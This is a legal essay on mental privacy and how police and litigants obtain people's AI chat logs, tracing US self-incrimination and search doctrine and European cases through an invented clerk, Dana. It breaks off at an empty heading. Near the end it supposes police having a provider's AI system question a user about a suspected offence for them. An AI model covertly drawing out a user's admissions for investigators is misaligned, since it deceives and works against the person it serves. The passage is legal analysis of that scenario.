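# Mental privacy when people think out loud with AI systems

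## What people tell AI systems and who can obtain it

Hundreds of millions of people now think things through in writing with AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the company that runs the system (the provider) usually keeps a copy. Police, prosecutors and opponents in lawsuits have begun to use those copies as evidence. This has started a dispute about mental privacy, meaning a person's control over whether others learn the content of their thoughts, and about what should stop an investigator from reading the record.

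An invented example shows what a chat history can hold. Dana, a payroll clerk, uses the same chatbot three times in a week. On Monday she uploads her lease and asks for help with a letter to a landlord who has kept her deposit. On Wednesday she lists the reasons for and against a job in another city, including the state of her marriage. Late on Saturday she writes that she approved a colleague's overtime claim although she knew he had padded the hours, and asks whether that was wrong. The reply includes a question about the amount, which she answers.

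An AI conversation consists of the user's prompts, typed or spoken, and the system's replies. The stored copy is called the chat log. ChatGPT users can download an archive of every conversation, with its times, details of the model that answered, and account information, according to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026). Dana's landlord will see only the letter she sends him, but her log also contains the three earlier drafts, including one in which she threatened to report him to the tax office. The provider may also hold the lease she uploaded and, if she left the memory feature on, short notes about her that the system carries from one conversation to the next. Investigators can also ask for account and connection records. A federal warrant of September 2025 demanded a ChatGPT user's names, account credentials, session histories and IP addresses (the numbers that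 identify an internet connection), according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress.

A provider may keep Dana's chats even after Dana deletes them, because a court can order it to preserve deleted chats.

### How much of the use is personal

Adam Fry, who runs consumer products at OpenAI, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion in November 2026, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). In a February survey of 5,119 US adults by Pew Research Center, 49% said they use AI chatbots, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). One in ten said they use chatbots for emotional support (Pew Research Center, 2026). Among adults under 30 it was one in five, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

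Surveys record what people remember and are willing to admit, so studies of actual logs are a better guide to proportions. The largest of these, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues at OpenAI and two universities, is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025; a later paper has the same main title). It sampled about 1.1 million conversations on consumer accounts between May 2024 and mid-2025, took one message from each, and used language models to sort the messages so that no person read them. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. About 11% of messages expressed views or feelings without asking for anything. Only 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection, but users sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so that share amounts to roughly 50 million a day. The sample left out deleted conversations and users who had opted out of model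 training, which are plausibly the conversations and people with the most sensitive material.

*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Claude's provider, Anthropic, measured how often people ask Claude what they themselves should do. Researchers drew a million conversations from March and April 2026, cut them to about 639,000 from distinct users, and used an automated classifier to find these requests. "Should I stop taking this drug?" would count, but a general question about the drug's side effects would not. About 6% of the conversations qualified. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance.

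Roy Chowdhury and Garimella worked from whole histories. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to hand over their complete ChatGPT archives, 202,590 conversations in all, after a script had stripped out names and contact details. Personal use accounted for 55 to 64% of conversations in each country. Conversations in which people mainly expressed themselves rose from a few percent to about a fifth over three years, and the rise also appeared within individual users, so newcomers do not explain it. (The participants came from Clickworker, a site for small paid online tasks, and many were students, so these are not national estimates. The study also defined expression somewhat differently from the OpenAI team.)

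One of the two authors then read 400 of the expressive conversations in full. Very few only expressed feelings. Nearly all contained a request, and the personal disclosure made the request specific. For example, one user lists symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does, and another explains that an online seller has taken a huge sum and gone silent. This partly explains how "personal reflection" can be a tiny category even though logs are full of personal facts. A classifier that sorts conversations by their most prominent topic, as Anthropic's did, would probably file Dana's Wednesday question under careers and not record the marriage.

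Findings about what people tell AI systems depend a good deal on which conversations are sampled. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 37,845 conversations from WildChat, a public collection whose contributors got free chatbot access in return for letting researchers record their conversations. Most of the conversations were work-related, though the study counted academic tasks as work. People who know that researchers will keep a transcript may also avoid private subjects such as their marriages.

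Counting people instead of messages gives much higher figures. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports a survey of ChatGPT users in which 47% had used the system for health and wellness advice, 35% for personal finances, 27% for mental health support and 13% for legal guidance. Counts of people are more useful for assessing mental privacy because an investigator reads one person's log, not a random sample of everyone's messages, and a single conversation in a year of routine use may matter.

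### Five routes to a chat log

The most direct way to read Dana's chats is to open them on her phone. Anyone who can unlock it can read whatever history the account still shows, and the provider may never find out. Police generally need a warrant to do this. The Supreme Court ruled in *Riley v. California* (2014) that stored phone data can reveal "the privacies of life", according to *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, the law firm Perkins Coie's account of a 2026 conference panel.

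Investigators can also serve the provider with a warrant or another legal order, which works even if the phone is locked or lost. They normally name an account, but in the September 2025 case, a child exploitation investigation, they knew the suspect only by an online username. He had told an undercover investigator about two of his ChatGPT prompts, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting a Star Trek character, and the warrant ordered OpenAI to disclose details of the user who had entered that prompt. Lawyers call this a reverse prompt warrant, which requires a provider to identify a user from the text of a prompt.

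An opponent in a lawsuit can obtain AI conversations without police involvement, because civil discovery lets each side demand relevant records from the other before trial. TechSpot describes a lawsuit over social media addiction that a teenager known by the initials R.K.C. brought against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube. Defense lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including a conversation in which he asked what his father had meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. In a Michigan employment dispute, a tire salesman had asked ChatGPT whether anyone could retrieve deleted emails. His former employer cited the question and argued that he had tried to hide evidence.

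Providers sometimes contact the police without waiting for a request. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's software flags conversations that suggest danger, and staff can review them. If the reviewers conclude that another person faces a credible and immediate threat, the company may alert the authorities. It reported a Florida user who had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. Police found that he had sent her anonymous messages, and he later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation.

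Finally, police can obtain conversations without a warrant if the user consents. A Missouri student whom police suspected of damaging 17 parked cars let officers search his phone. They found that he had asked ChatGPT, "Is there any way they could know it was me". Michael Price, a defense lawyer who litigates search cases, told *The Washington Post* that "most people consent" and that they should not.

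### How often it happens

Nobody knows how many court cases have involved chatbot conversations. *The Washington Post* reviewed public records in August 2026 and found such conversations in 12 cases over two years. TechSpot and *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) both report this count. Some of the cases are serious. Prosecutors in the Palisades fire case cited a defendant's prompts about fire, and ABC17 News reports that court papers in a double-murder case quote the accused asking ChatGPT, "How would they find out."

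The true number is at least 12, and perhaps much higher, because much of the evidence that police and litigants collect never becomes public. The Missouri student and the Florida man both pleaded guilty, as most American defendants do, and a guilty plea means there is no trial at which to present the evidence. Settlements can likewise keep evidence in lawsuits from becoming public. A chat log can also lead detectives to a witness or a receipt and then be left out of the case file because the receipt is better evidence. The count of 12 can't be turned into a rate without knowing in how many cases investigators looked for chat logs.

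OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments and law enforcement in the second half of 2025, over four times the number a year earlier. This figure covers only one provider and excludes phones that officers searched by hand, and it is unclear how many of the disclosures included conversations. It is still very small compared with a billion users. The public numbers support little more than the conclusion that the practice is growing from a low base.

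### The law in outline

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment limits searches and seizures by the government. A search takes place when officials intrude on a person's property to get information or violate an expectation of privacy that society recognizes as reasonable. Officials ordinarily need a warrant, which is a judge's written authorization. To get one, they must show probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence, and describe precisely what they will search and take, a requirement called particularity. These limits don't apply to Dana's landlord, who is a private party.

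Dana has a further problem because she gave her words to a company. Under the third-party doctrine, the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect information a person voluntarily gives to someone else. The Supreme Court applied this rule to bank records in 1976, then limited it in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), where police had obtained 127 days of a man's phone location data without a warrant. The Court reasoned that people don't truly volunteer this data, since a phone generates it just by operating, and that it reveals intimate details of a person's life. In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service could find no federal court that had decided whether the third-party doctrine applies to chat logs. The Supreme Court had heard *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about location records held by Google that bears on the same question, in April 2026.

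The Stored Communications Act of 1986 also provides some protection. It governs when providers may or must disclose stored communications, and it requires anything from a subpoena to a warrant depending on how revealing the data are. The lawyers on the panel that Perkins Coie describes thought chats could reasonably count as the "content" of communications, for which police need a warrant, but conceded that a court might read the Act's aging definitions differently. The Act does not itself bar evidence that police obtain in breach of it, which is one reason defense lawyers care so much about the constitutional question.

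The Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination bars the government from compelling anyone to testify against themselves in a criminal case. The right covers only testimonial acts, those that communicate the contents of a person's mind, so it doesn't cover giving blood or a fingerprint. Handing over documents on demand can qualify, because through this act of production the person may admit that the documents exist, are genuine and are in their possession. But nobody compelled Dana to type her Saturday question, and police who get the log from the provider don't need anything from her.

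Legal privilege keeps certain confidential communications, such as those between a client and a lawyer, out of evidence. It depends on the relationship between the parties, not on whether the communication was compelled. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York declined to apply it to a defendant's chats with Claude, as Orrick's *Court Rules AI Conversations Are Not Privileged* (2026) explains.

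Human-rights treaties also protect freedom of thought. This protection is absolute for inner thoughts and beliefs, but states may restrict their outward expression. Some writers argue for a wider right to cognitive liberty, the right to think for oneself without interference, monitoring or punishment. Much of the case for either right rests on the chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech, reading or inquiry because they fear being watched. Dana might not have asked whether she had done wrong if she had pictured her employer's lawyers reading her question.

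### Six positions

Some people regard AI conversations as ordinary evidence and would let investigators obtain them on the same terms as emails, search histories and diaries. Others compare them to private papers and would require a warrant based on probable cause that limits what police may read. Some go further and argue that thinking with an AI system is still thinking, so the law should protect the log as it protects thought. Supporters of a new legal privilege would keep at least some conversations out of evidence, as the law does for conversations with lawyers and therapists. People mainly worried about violence want providers to watch for signs of danger and tell the police. Others would rely on retention limits and technical design, because providers cannot hand over records they did not keep.

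## The view that AI conversations are ordinary evidence

People who hold this view see nothing legally new in a chat log. Dana, the payroll clerk, typed her Saturday question about the overtime claim voluntarily. A court could have read the same admission in a diary or a letter to her sister, and they think that typing it to an AI system gives her no extra protection. They accept that police can't search chat logs at will and need a warrant where the law requires one.

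They also argue that courts need this evidence. American courts still repeat an old English maxim that the public has a right to every man's evidence. Murder and fraud cases depend on what the accused intended or knew, and witnesses can rarely testify to that. *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence* (Malkin, 2026) describes an 18-year-old in Virginia, Ja-Zion Robertson, who had asked Snapchat's chatbot about shooting people who stepped onto his property "with hostile intent". A court sentenced him to 25 years for first-degree murder. An accused person may need such evidence as badly as a prosecutor does. If Dana told investigators that her colleague had fooled her, the colleague's lawyer would want her log, because it shows that she knew.

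Courts have long admitted material at least as intimate as conversations with AI. Malkin recalls a New Jersey nurse who was accused of murdering her husband and whose internet searches included "How to commit murder". Diaries have no special status either. In 1994 Senator Bob Packwood unsuccessfully asked the Supreme Court to keep his diaries from the Senate's ethics committee. *Fifth Amendment and Diaries* (1994) discusses the dispute.

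The obvious objection is that Dana's own words would convict her, which the Fifth Amendment seems to forbid. American courts once accepted a version of this objection and took about a century to abandon it.

### How private papers lost their protection

*Boyd v. United States* (1886) concerned two partners who had supplied glass for a government building and claimed the right to import 35 more cases duty-free. The government thought the claim too large and obtained a court order for their invoice from an earlier shipment of 29 cases. The Supreme Court ruled that the invoice should not have been admitted as evidence. It held that forcing a man to produce his private books and papers makes him a witness against himself, and it treated a search for such papers as equivalent to an order to produce them. Dana would have had a good argument under *Boyd*.

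The next important case was *Schmerber v. California* (1966), in which a driver had objected to a blood test after a serious accident. The state had compelled him and the result incriminated him, but the Court held that blood is not testimony, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Recognition of Fifth Amendment Protection for Acts of Production* (2004). A blood sample communicates nothing that the suspect thinks or knows. For the same reason, police can make a suspect give a handwriting sample, speak for a voice comparison or try on clothing.

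The ruling in *Schmerber* did not extend to papers, because papers communicate what someone thinks. The decisive case on papers was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Fisher v. United States* (1976). Taxpayers under investigation had collected their accountants' working papers and given them to their lawyers, and the Internal Revenue Service demanded the papers from the lawyers. Justice Byron White's opinion held that this demand did not compel the taxpayers to do anything, since it was addressed to their lawyers. White also concluded that the taxpayers could not have refused to hand over the papers if they had kept them. The accountants had written the papers voluntarily, and an order to hand over an existing document doesn't make anyone "restate, repeat, or affirm the truth" of what is in it.

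White also explained why the right against self-incrimination can't serve as a general right to privacy, and this is probably the best legal argument for the ordinary-evidence view. The Fourth Amendment lets officials invade privacy when they have a good enough reason and a warrant, but under the Fifth Amendment no judge can authorize a forced confession, however strong the suspicion. If the Fifth Amendment covered private writing as such, officials couldn't get a warrant even for a kidnapper's notes about where the victim is. White's opinion left the protection of private information to other rules, including the Fourth Amendment, the First Amendment and legal privileges.

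Two months later, in *Andresen v. Maryland* (1976), the Court applied this reasoning to a search. Investigators had taken business records from a man's offices, including statements he had written. The Court allowed prosecutors to use them because nobody had required him to write the statements or to say anything when investigators took the records.

In *United States v. Doe* (1984), the Supreme Court considered five broad subpoenas for the records of a man's businesses. It held that the Fifth Amendment did not protect the contents of the records, which he had written voluntarily. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote in a concurring opinion that the Amendment gives "absolutely no protection for the contents of private papers of any kind".

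No other justice joined that opinion, and the sentence goes further than the Court had. *Doe* was about business records, and *Fisher* was about accountants' papers. White's opinion in *Fisher* left open whether taxpayers could refuse to produce their own tax records. *Documents and the Fifth Amendment* points out that the Court has never expressly overruled *Boyd*, but concludes that only the protection for the act of handing documents over has survived in practice. A defendant could therefore still argue that a conversation about guilt is a private paper of the kind the Court has not ruled on, though the argument would probably fail.

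In 1976, Justice William Brennan agreed with the result in *Fisher* but could find no principle for protecting what is in a person's head but not the same thing written on paper. He wrote that people use pen and paper to think private thoughts, and would do so less if they feared that the state could make them hand over the page. As part of the case for protecting thought, some writers now want to extend the right to devices or to thoughts themselves. In *Silence and Nontestimonial Evidence*, Lin (2021) objects to current doctrine on other grounds, calling it "neither logically nor historically credible" and arguing that suspects once also had a right not to supply documents.

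Brennan's point is strong against orders to hand over a diary, but it has less force against a warrant served on a company, because the writer then does nothing.

### What handing something over admits

*Fisher* did leave one protection in place, for the act of production. Even when the contents of documents are unprotected, a person can still refuse a demand for them if complying would be testimonial and would help convict him, for instance by admitting that the documents exist.

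The taxpayers in *Fisher* still lost, because their admissions would have given the government no new information. It already knew where the papers were, and the accountants who wrote them could confirm they were genuine. Courts call this the foregone-conclusion exception. *Fisher* held that "[t]he question is not of testimony but of surrender" when the exception applies, quoting an older case.

*United States v. Hubbell* (2000) is at the other end of the scale. Webster Hubbell had pleaded guilty to tax evasion and fraud and promised to cooperate with the Whitewater investigation, an inquiry into dealings around President Clinton. The prosecutor suspected he was holding back and demanded documents in eleven broad categories, including any record of a source of money for him or his family over more than three years. Hubbell invoked the Fifth Amendment. The prosecutor then obtained an immunity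 order, which forced Hubbell to comply but barred the government from using his compelled testimony, or anything derived from it, against him. Hubbell delivered 13,120 pages, and the prosecutor used them to charge him with other, apparently unrelated crimes.

The Supreme Court did not allow it, because Hubbell had to make extensive use of "the contents of his own mind" to answer the demand. He had to search his memory, decide which papers fitted each category and assemble them. The Court compared this to telling an inquisitor the combination to a wall safe, rather than surrendering the key to a strongbox. The prosecutor argued that the papers were a foregone conclusion, because any businessman has business and tax records. The Court held that this generalization was not enough, because the government had not shown that it already knew these particular papers existed or where they were.

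### One log, four routes

Suppose that detectives come to suspect Dana of helping her colleague to defraud their employer, and want her Saturday conversation.

They can get it from the provider. The warrant then compels the company to find the account and copy the file, while Dana does nothing and may not know. The Fifth Amendment doesn't protect her here, and *Fisher* quotes an older statement of the reason: "A party is privileged from producing evidence but not from its production." The provider can't refuse on her behalf either, because a corporation has no right against self-incrimination and can't object that its records would incriminate someone else. Any protection Dana has must come from the Fourth Amendment or the Stored Communications Act. She may be better placed there since the Supreme Court narrowed the third-party doctrine in *Chatrie v. United States*, as Sherman (2026) reports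 in *Supreme Court rules constitutional privacy protections apply to cellphone users location history*.

Police can also **seize her phone while it is unlocked**. Suppose officers with a warrant arrest her at a bus stop as she scrolls through her chats, and one of them takes the phone and keeps the screen awake. As in *Andresen*, she wrote the material voluntarily and nobody has made her communicate anything since. If an officer asks whether the phone is hers and she says yes, that answer is testimonial and she could have declined to give it, but her right to stay silent doesn't cover the conversation on the screen.

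They could also ask a court to **order Dana to sign in, export the log and hand it over**. What she typed on Saturday would still be unprotected, but handing over the file would admit that the account exists, that she controls it and that the file is genuine. Whether she can refuse depends on what the detectives already know and how they word the order. If the provider's records tie the account to her and an employee can authenticate the file, her position resembles that of the taxpayers in *Fisher*. If the order demands every conversation about money, overtime or her colleague, on any AI service she has used, she would have to remember and sort, as Hubbell did. A prosecutor who argued that everyone her age uses a chatbot would be repeating the argument about businessmen that the Court rejected in *Hubbell*.

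An order for the whole archive of one named account falls somewhere between the two. Pressing an export button takes far less thought than sorting 13,120 pages, and a court might well regard it as surrender. Giving her immunity would not help the detectives much, because under *Hubbell* they could not use anything they found through her compelled admissions.

Detectives who can get the conversation from the provider will seldom bother with an export order. These orders, and the Fifth Amendment protection against them, matter mainly when the provider has no copy, for instance because Dana ran the AI system on her own computer. The protection is therefore rather haphazard, because it depends far more on where the file is stored than on how private the conversation was.

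If the phone is locked and the detectives order Dana to unlock it, the order does compel her personally. American courts disagree about whether the Fifth Amendment lets her refuse.

### Passcodes, fingerprints and faces

Unlocking a phone creates no document, but the Indiana Supreme Court held in *Seo v. State* that a suspect who hands over an unlocked phone communicates that she knows the password, that the files on the phone exist and that she possessed them. The ruling, quoted by Indiana Courts (2020), lets a suspect refuse to unlock the phone unless the state can show that it already knows these things.

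Pennsylvania's and Utah's highest courts have also sided with suspects. In the Utah case, *State v. Valdez* (2023), the state compared giving a passcode to handing over a physical key. The court disagreed because telling police a passcode explicitly communicates information from the suspect's mind, according to the ABA Journal. It also refused to apply the foregone-conclusion exception. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy explains that courts use that analysis to work out what an act implies, which is unnecessary when a suspect states the information directly.

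The New Jersey Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *State v. Andrews* (2020). It accepted that disclosing a passcode is testimonial, but held that prosecutors could compel Andrews to disclose his because they already knew that the phones were his and that he could open them. The court stressed that the search was narrow and that its ruling did not allow a "fishing expedition", according to *New Jersey Supreme Court Finds Passcode Disclosure Testimonial* (2020), a summary by the privacy advocacy group EPIC. The Illinois Supreme Court has since allowed compelled passcode disclosure too.

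Much of this disagreement is over what must be a foregone conclusion. In New Jersey, the test is whether the state already knows that the passcode exists, that the suspect has it and that it works. An Illinois appeals court had applied the test to the files instead, since they are what the police are really after. The Illinois Supreme Court later rejected that approach, as Techdirt's *Top Court In Illinois Says Compelling Password Production Isn’t A Fifth Amendment Violation* recounts. The choice would probably decide Dana's case. Detectives need only show that the phone is hers if the test applies to the passcode, but if it applies to the files, they must show that they already know about the Saturday conversation, perhaps because she mentioned it to a coworker.

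Critics say the exception in the New Jersey test would leave little of the rule, because almost everyone who owns a phone knows how to open it (Law Journal Newsletters, 2021). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued in a brief to the US Supreme Court that the exception should not apply to passcodes at all, because entering one does not produce any document (EFF, 2023). *Hubbell* seems to support the criticism, because the Court there refused to accept a broad assumption about what people own in place of knowledge of what the defendant had. But the New Jersey court did not rely on an assumption. The prosecutors had a warrant for the phones and evidence of whose they were, and a suspect who refuses to give a passcode can make the warrant worthless.

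Federal trial judges disagree even within a single district. In New York's Southern District, one judge applied the exception to a passcode in 2023. In March 2024, another limited it to nonverbal acts, such as surrendering the key to a safe, according to Barclay Damon's *Must Defendants Unlock Their Cellphones?* (2025), a law firm's guide. In the Indiana Attorney General's *Brief of Indiana and 16 Other States as Amici Curiae* (2024), seventeen states asked the Supreme Court to settle the matter by taking the Utah case. The Court declined, according to iDrop News' *Can Police Make You Unlock Your iPhone?*, as it had declined the New Jersey case in 2021.

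Unlocking a phone with a fingerprint might seem like an easier legal question, since police have taken suspects' fingerprints for over a century. In *United States v. Payne* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court for western states, upheld police use of a parolee's thumb to unlock his phone. In a passage quoted by Reason, the judges wrote that this "required no cognitive exertion" and so belonged in the same category as blood draws and fingerprinting at booking.

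In January 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result in *United States v. Brown*. An FBI agent had found a phone in the bedroom of Peter Schwartz, a defendant in the January 6 Capitol riot cases, and had him open it with his fingerprint. The court observed that most people set only one or two fingers to unlock a phone, so by opening it Schwartz showed that he knew which finger worked and that he controlled the device. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Cellphone Ruling Upends Law Enforcement Protocol*, the court compared the act to a lie-detector test, where investigators also use a bodily response to learn what is in a suspect's mind. The Fifth Amendment did not protect Schwartz's files as such, but the court suppressed what the FBI had found on the phone because the agents had reached it through compelled testimony.

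The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Payne had already told the officers which phone was his, and the Ninth Circuit treated the unlocking as something officers did with his thumb. Schwartz responded to a command, and his response supplied the information. On that reading, police have a stronger legal position when they press a suspect's finger to the sensor than when they tell the suspect to open the phone. Lower courts have still split on the question, and the Army's criminal appeals court found *Brown* persuasive, according to the Federalist Society's *Do Compelled Biometrics Violate the Fifth Amendment?*. A suspect should have an even weaker argument against unlocking by face, since an officer can hold up the phone and the suspect doesn't have to choose a finger.

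Commentators find the outcome odd. *Opening Pandora's Phone*, a 2025 law review article, observes that a passcode as simple as 1-1-1-1 commonly receives protection while a fingerprint that does the same job may not. People who believe that the Fifth Amendment protects privacy will find this indefensible, because both locks protect the same conversation. The distinction is acceptable on the ordinary-evidence view, which holds that the Amendment forbids the state to extract what is in a suspect's mind, and that this includes a passcode but not a fingerprint.

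### The European version of the line

The European Court of Human Rights draws a similar line. In *Saunders v. the United Kingdom* (1996), government inspectors had used legal powers to make a company chief answer questions, and prosecutors later used his answers at his trial. The Court found a violation of his right to a fair trial, which includes the right not to incriminate oneself. It held that the right against self-incrimination protects an accused person's will to stay silent, but does not cover material that has "an existence independent of the will of the suspect", such as blood, fingerprints or documents taken under a warrant.

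In *Jalloh v. Germany* (2006), German police had a doctor force an emetic through a tube in a suspect's nose to make him bring up a bag of cocaine he had swallowed. The bag existed independently of his wishes, but the Court still found a violation, partly because of the degree of force. The Court also considers the nature of the compulsion, the public interest in the case, the safeguards and how prosecutors use the evidence. A chat log on a company's server seems an easy case under both rulings, because it exists independently of Dana's present wishes and copying it requires no force against her. Loeb & Loeb's *Defending Human Agency in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's article that argues for stronger protection of prompts, concedes that neither American nor European law is likely to provide it through the right against self-incrimination.

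Courts have now tested the *Saunders* line in cases about passwords. French police stopped Lamin Minteh for driving without a seatbelt and found cash bearing traces of drugs, cannabis resin and a phone. He refused to give the codes to his phones, and a court convicted him of the refusal, which is a crime in France. The police never got into the phones. In May 2026 the European Court of Human Rights declared his complaint inadmissible in *Minteh v. France* (2026). The Court reasoned that the police wanted data that already existed on phones in their possession, which they could in theory have opened by technical means. Belgium's highest court also allows penalties for suspects who know an access code and refuse to give it, as Chini reports in *Suspects can be obliged to give up access code to phone*.

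The legal scholar Javier Escobar Veas makes two objections to this reasoning in Verfassungsblog's *Compelled Decryption of a Mobile Phone* (2026). First, the Court overlooked what the police actually demanded. A password exists only in the suspect's memory, and knowing it is itself evidence of control over the phone. Second, if it matters that the police could have broken in anyway, a suspect's rights shrink whenever forensic software improves. He would ask instead whether the state is forcing the accused to take an active part in building the case against himself. His test explains better than *Saunders* why a password differs from a fingerprint. It still wouldn't protect Dana's log if police got it from the provider, since she takes no part in that.

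The European approach may also treat an export order differently from a warrant served on the provider. In some earlier cases, the Court protected people whom authorities threatened with penalties unless they handed over documents the authorities did not have. It allowed similar demands in later tax cases, so Dana could not be sure of winning, but she would have a better argument if hers were the only copy.

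### When the system asks the questions

So far the ordinary-evidence view has the stronger argument about the contents of conversations. Its comparison with diaries is weaker, because a diary doesn't question its writer. Dana gave the amount of the claim when the system asked for it, and she might never have written it down otherwise. A detective would want to know the amount, since it can decide how serious the offense is. Malkin notes that chatbots often encourage people to put their thoughts into words and may build on what they say, and Loeb & Loeb argue that people writing prompts don't censor themselves as they would for an audience.

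Those who hold this view can compare the log to letters exchanged with a curious friend instead of to a diary. A friend's questions may also draw out a confession, and a court can hear it. Compulsion, in the constitutional sense, has to come from the state. The Supreme Court applied this rule in an extreme case, *Colorado v. Connelly* (1986), where a mentally ill man had confessed to a killing because he believed that the voice of God had ordered him to. The Court held that his confession was voluntary for constitutional purposes because the police had done nothing to coerce it. If a perceived command from God doesn't count as compulsion, a chatbot's follow-up question certainly doesn't, and Dana was free to close the window.

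This reply is legally sound, but "voluntary" here means only that no official applied pressure. Dana may not have set out to make a record of her offense, and she might not have volunteered every detail unprompted.

The position would change somewhat if detectives persuaded the provider to have the system ask Dana how much money was involved and who else knew. A company that questions a user on police instructions is acting for the police, so the state would have taken part in the conversation. But it would still be hard to say that anyone had compelled her. As *Fisher* restated, the government may overhear and use private incriminating statements that nobody compelled, and American courts generally distinguish trickery from compulsion. In *Illinois v. Perkins* (1990), an undercover officer posed as a prisoner and drew out a fellow inmate's account of a murder. The Supreme Court held that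 the officer didn't have to give the usual warnings about the right to silence, because a suspect who thinks he is talking to another prisoner doesn't feel the pressure of a police interrogation. Dana would feel even less of that pressure, because she thinks she is talking to software.

She would have more protection in some situations. If police arrested her and had an AI system interview her at the station, they would presumably have to give her the warnings required by *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966). If prosecutors had already charged her, *Massiah v. United States* (1964) would bar the government from secretly and deliberately drawing statements out of her without her lawyer. And if a court ordered her to explain herself to a chatbot, the state would have compelled her to write the log, which is the situation in which *Fisher* still protects private papers, as the Heritage Foundation notes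 in its guide to the Constitution.

European law might offer protection earlier. In *Allan v. the United Kingdom* (2002), police placed an informer in the cell of a murder suspect who had refused to answer their questions, and coached the informer to press him. The European Court of Human Rights found that the informer's persistent questioning amounted to an interrogation and that the police had got around the suspect's decision to stay silent. If Dana refused to talk to detectives and they then had the system press her about the amount, she could make much the same complaint.

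## The view that AI conversations are private papers

People who hold this view mostly accept that the Fifth Amendment won't keep Dana's log from a detective. They rely instead on the Fourth, which protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" from unreasonable searches. They regard a chat log as a modern kind of paper that still belongs to Dana even though a company stores it, much as a suitcase left with a hotel still belongs to the guest. They therefore think investigators should need a warrant to read the log, and that the warrant should cover only the part that bears on the crime.

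Supporters of this view disagree with the ordinary-evidence view about whether the law requires a warrant at all and how much of a log a single warrant should let investigators search. Concern about overly broad warrants predates the United States. In *Entick v. Carrington* (1765), an English case that helped inspire the Fourth Amendment, the court ruled that officers with a general warrant could not "search, seize, and carry away all the papers of the subject". The law professor Orin Kerr quotes the passage in a brief to the Supreme Court, *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026).

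### From bank records to email

The main obstacle to this view is the third-party doctrine, which rests on two Supreme Court cases. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), investigators obtained a man's canceled checks and deposit slips from his bank. The Court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them, because he had voluntarily given the information to the bank, whose employees saw it in the ordinary course of business. The Court reasoned that he had taken the risk that the bank would pass it on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same reasoning to the numbers a man dialed on his home telephone.

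If this reasoning covers everything people give to companies, Dana has no Fourth Amendment claim. But a deposit slip reveals little about what a customer thinks, and a list of dialed numbers doesn't show what anyone said. The two cases left open how courts should treat the contents of private messages that a company holds.

A federal appeals court answered that question for email in *United States v. Warshak* (2010). The government had obtained about 27,000 of a businessman's emails from his internet provider without a warrant. The court held that he had a reasonable expectation of privacy in them, and that the Stored Communications Act was unconstitutional to the extent that it let the government demand the content of emails without a warrant. It distinguished *Miller* because the bank was the intended recipient of the depositor's information, whereas the internet provider only carried and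 stored the businessman's mail. Prosecutors could still use the emails because the investigators had relied on the Act in good faith. *Warshak* binds federal courts in only four states, but large providers have since generally insisted on a warrant for content.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the phone location case, was the first in which the Supreme Court itself limited the doctrine for digital records. The Court held that police generally need a warrant to get seven days or more of location data. It did not decide whether they need one for a shorter period, and the government soon argued that they do not.

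### *Chatrie v. United States*

On May 20, 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police learned little from witnesses and cameras except that he had seemed to be talking on a cell phone as he approached. They got a warrant ordering Google to produce location data for every phone within 150 meters of the building in the hour around the robbery. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users. The police narrowed the list to nine and then to three, and Google supplied the three names. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery.

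The data came from Location History, an optional Google service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters. Chatrie had turned it on, and the government argued that by doing so he had given up any claim to privacy in the data. It also argued that obtaining only two hours of data did not count as a search.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices, and Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result for different reasons. The lower court will now decide whether the warrant was valid, so Chatrie may still lose.

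Kagan took two tests from *Carpenter* for deciding whether the third-party doctrine applies. The first is how revealing the data are. Location History was easily revealing enough, since it logged a phone's location about 720 times a day, against about 101 for the records in *Carpenter*, and could even show which floor of a building someone was on. The second is whether the user truly shared the data, which Kagan took to mean wanting a third party to see or use it. She held that Chatrie had not shared his data in this sense. Google had repeatedly prompted users to turn the service on, often warning that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise, without saying in the prompt how often it would record their location. Google's access was "merely what happens when a user avails himself of one of the services" on a phone.

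Supporters of the private-papers view rely most on Kagan's passage about whose records these were. She described Location History as "a personal journal of a user's movements" and noted that users consulted it to recall a restaurant or a walk. She compared it to emails, documents, photographs and calendars that Google stores but "a user reasonably views as his own". The Court didn't need these comparisons to decide a case about location, but five justices signed them.

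### Does the reasoning reach a chat log?

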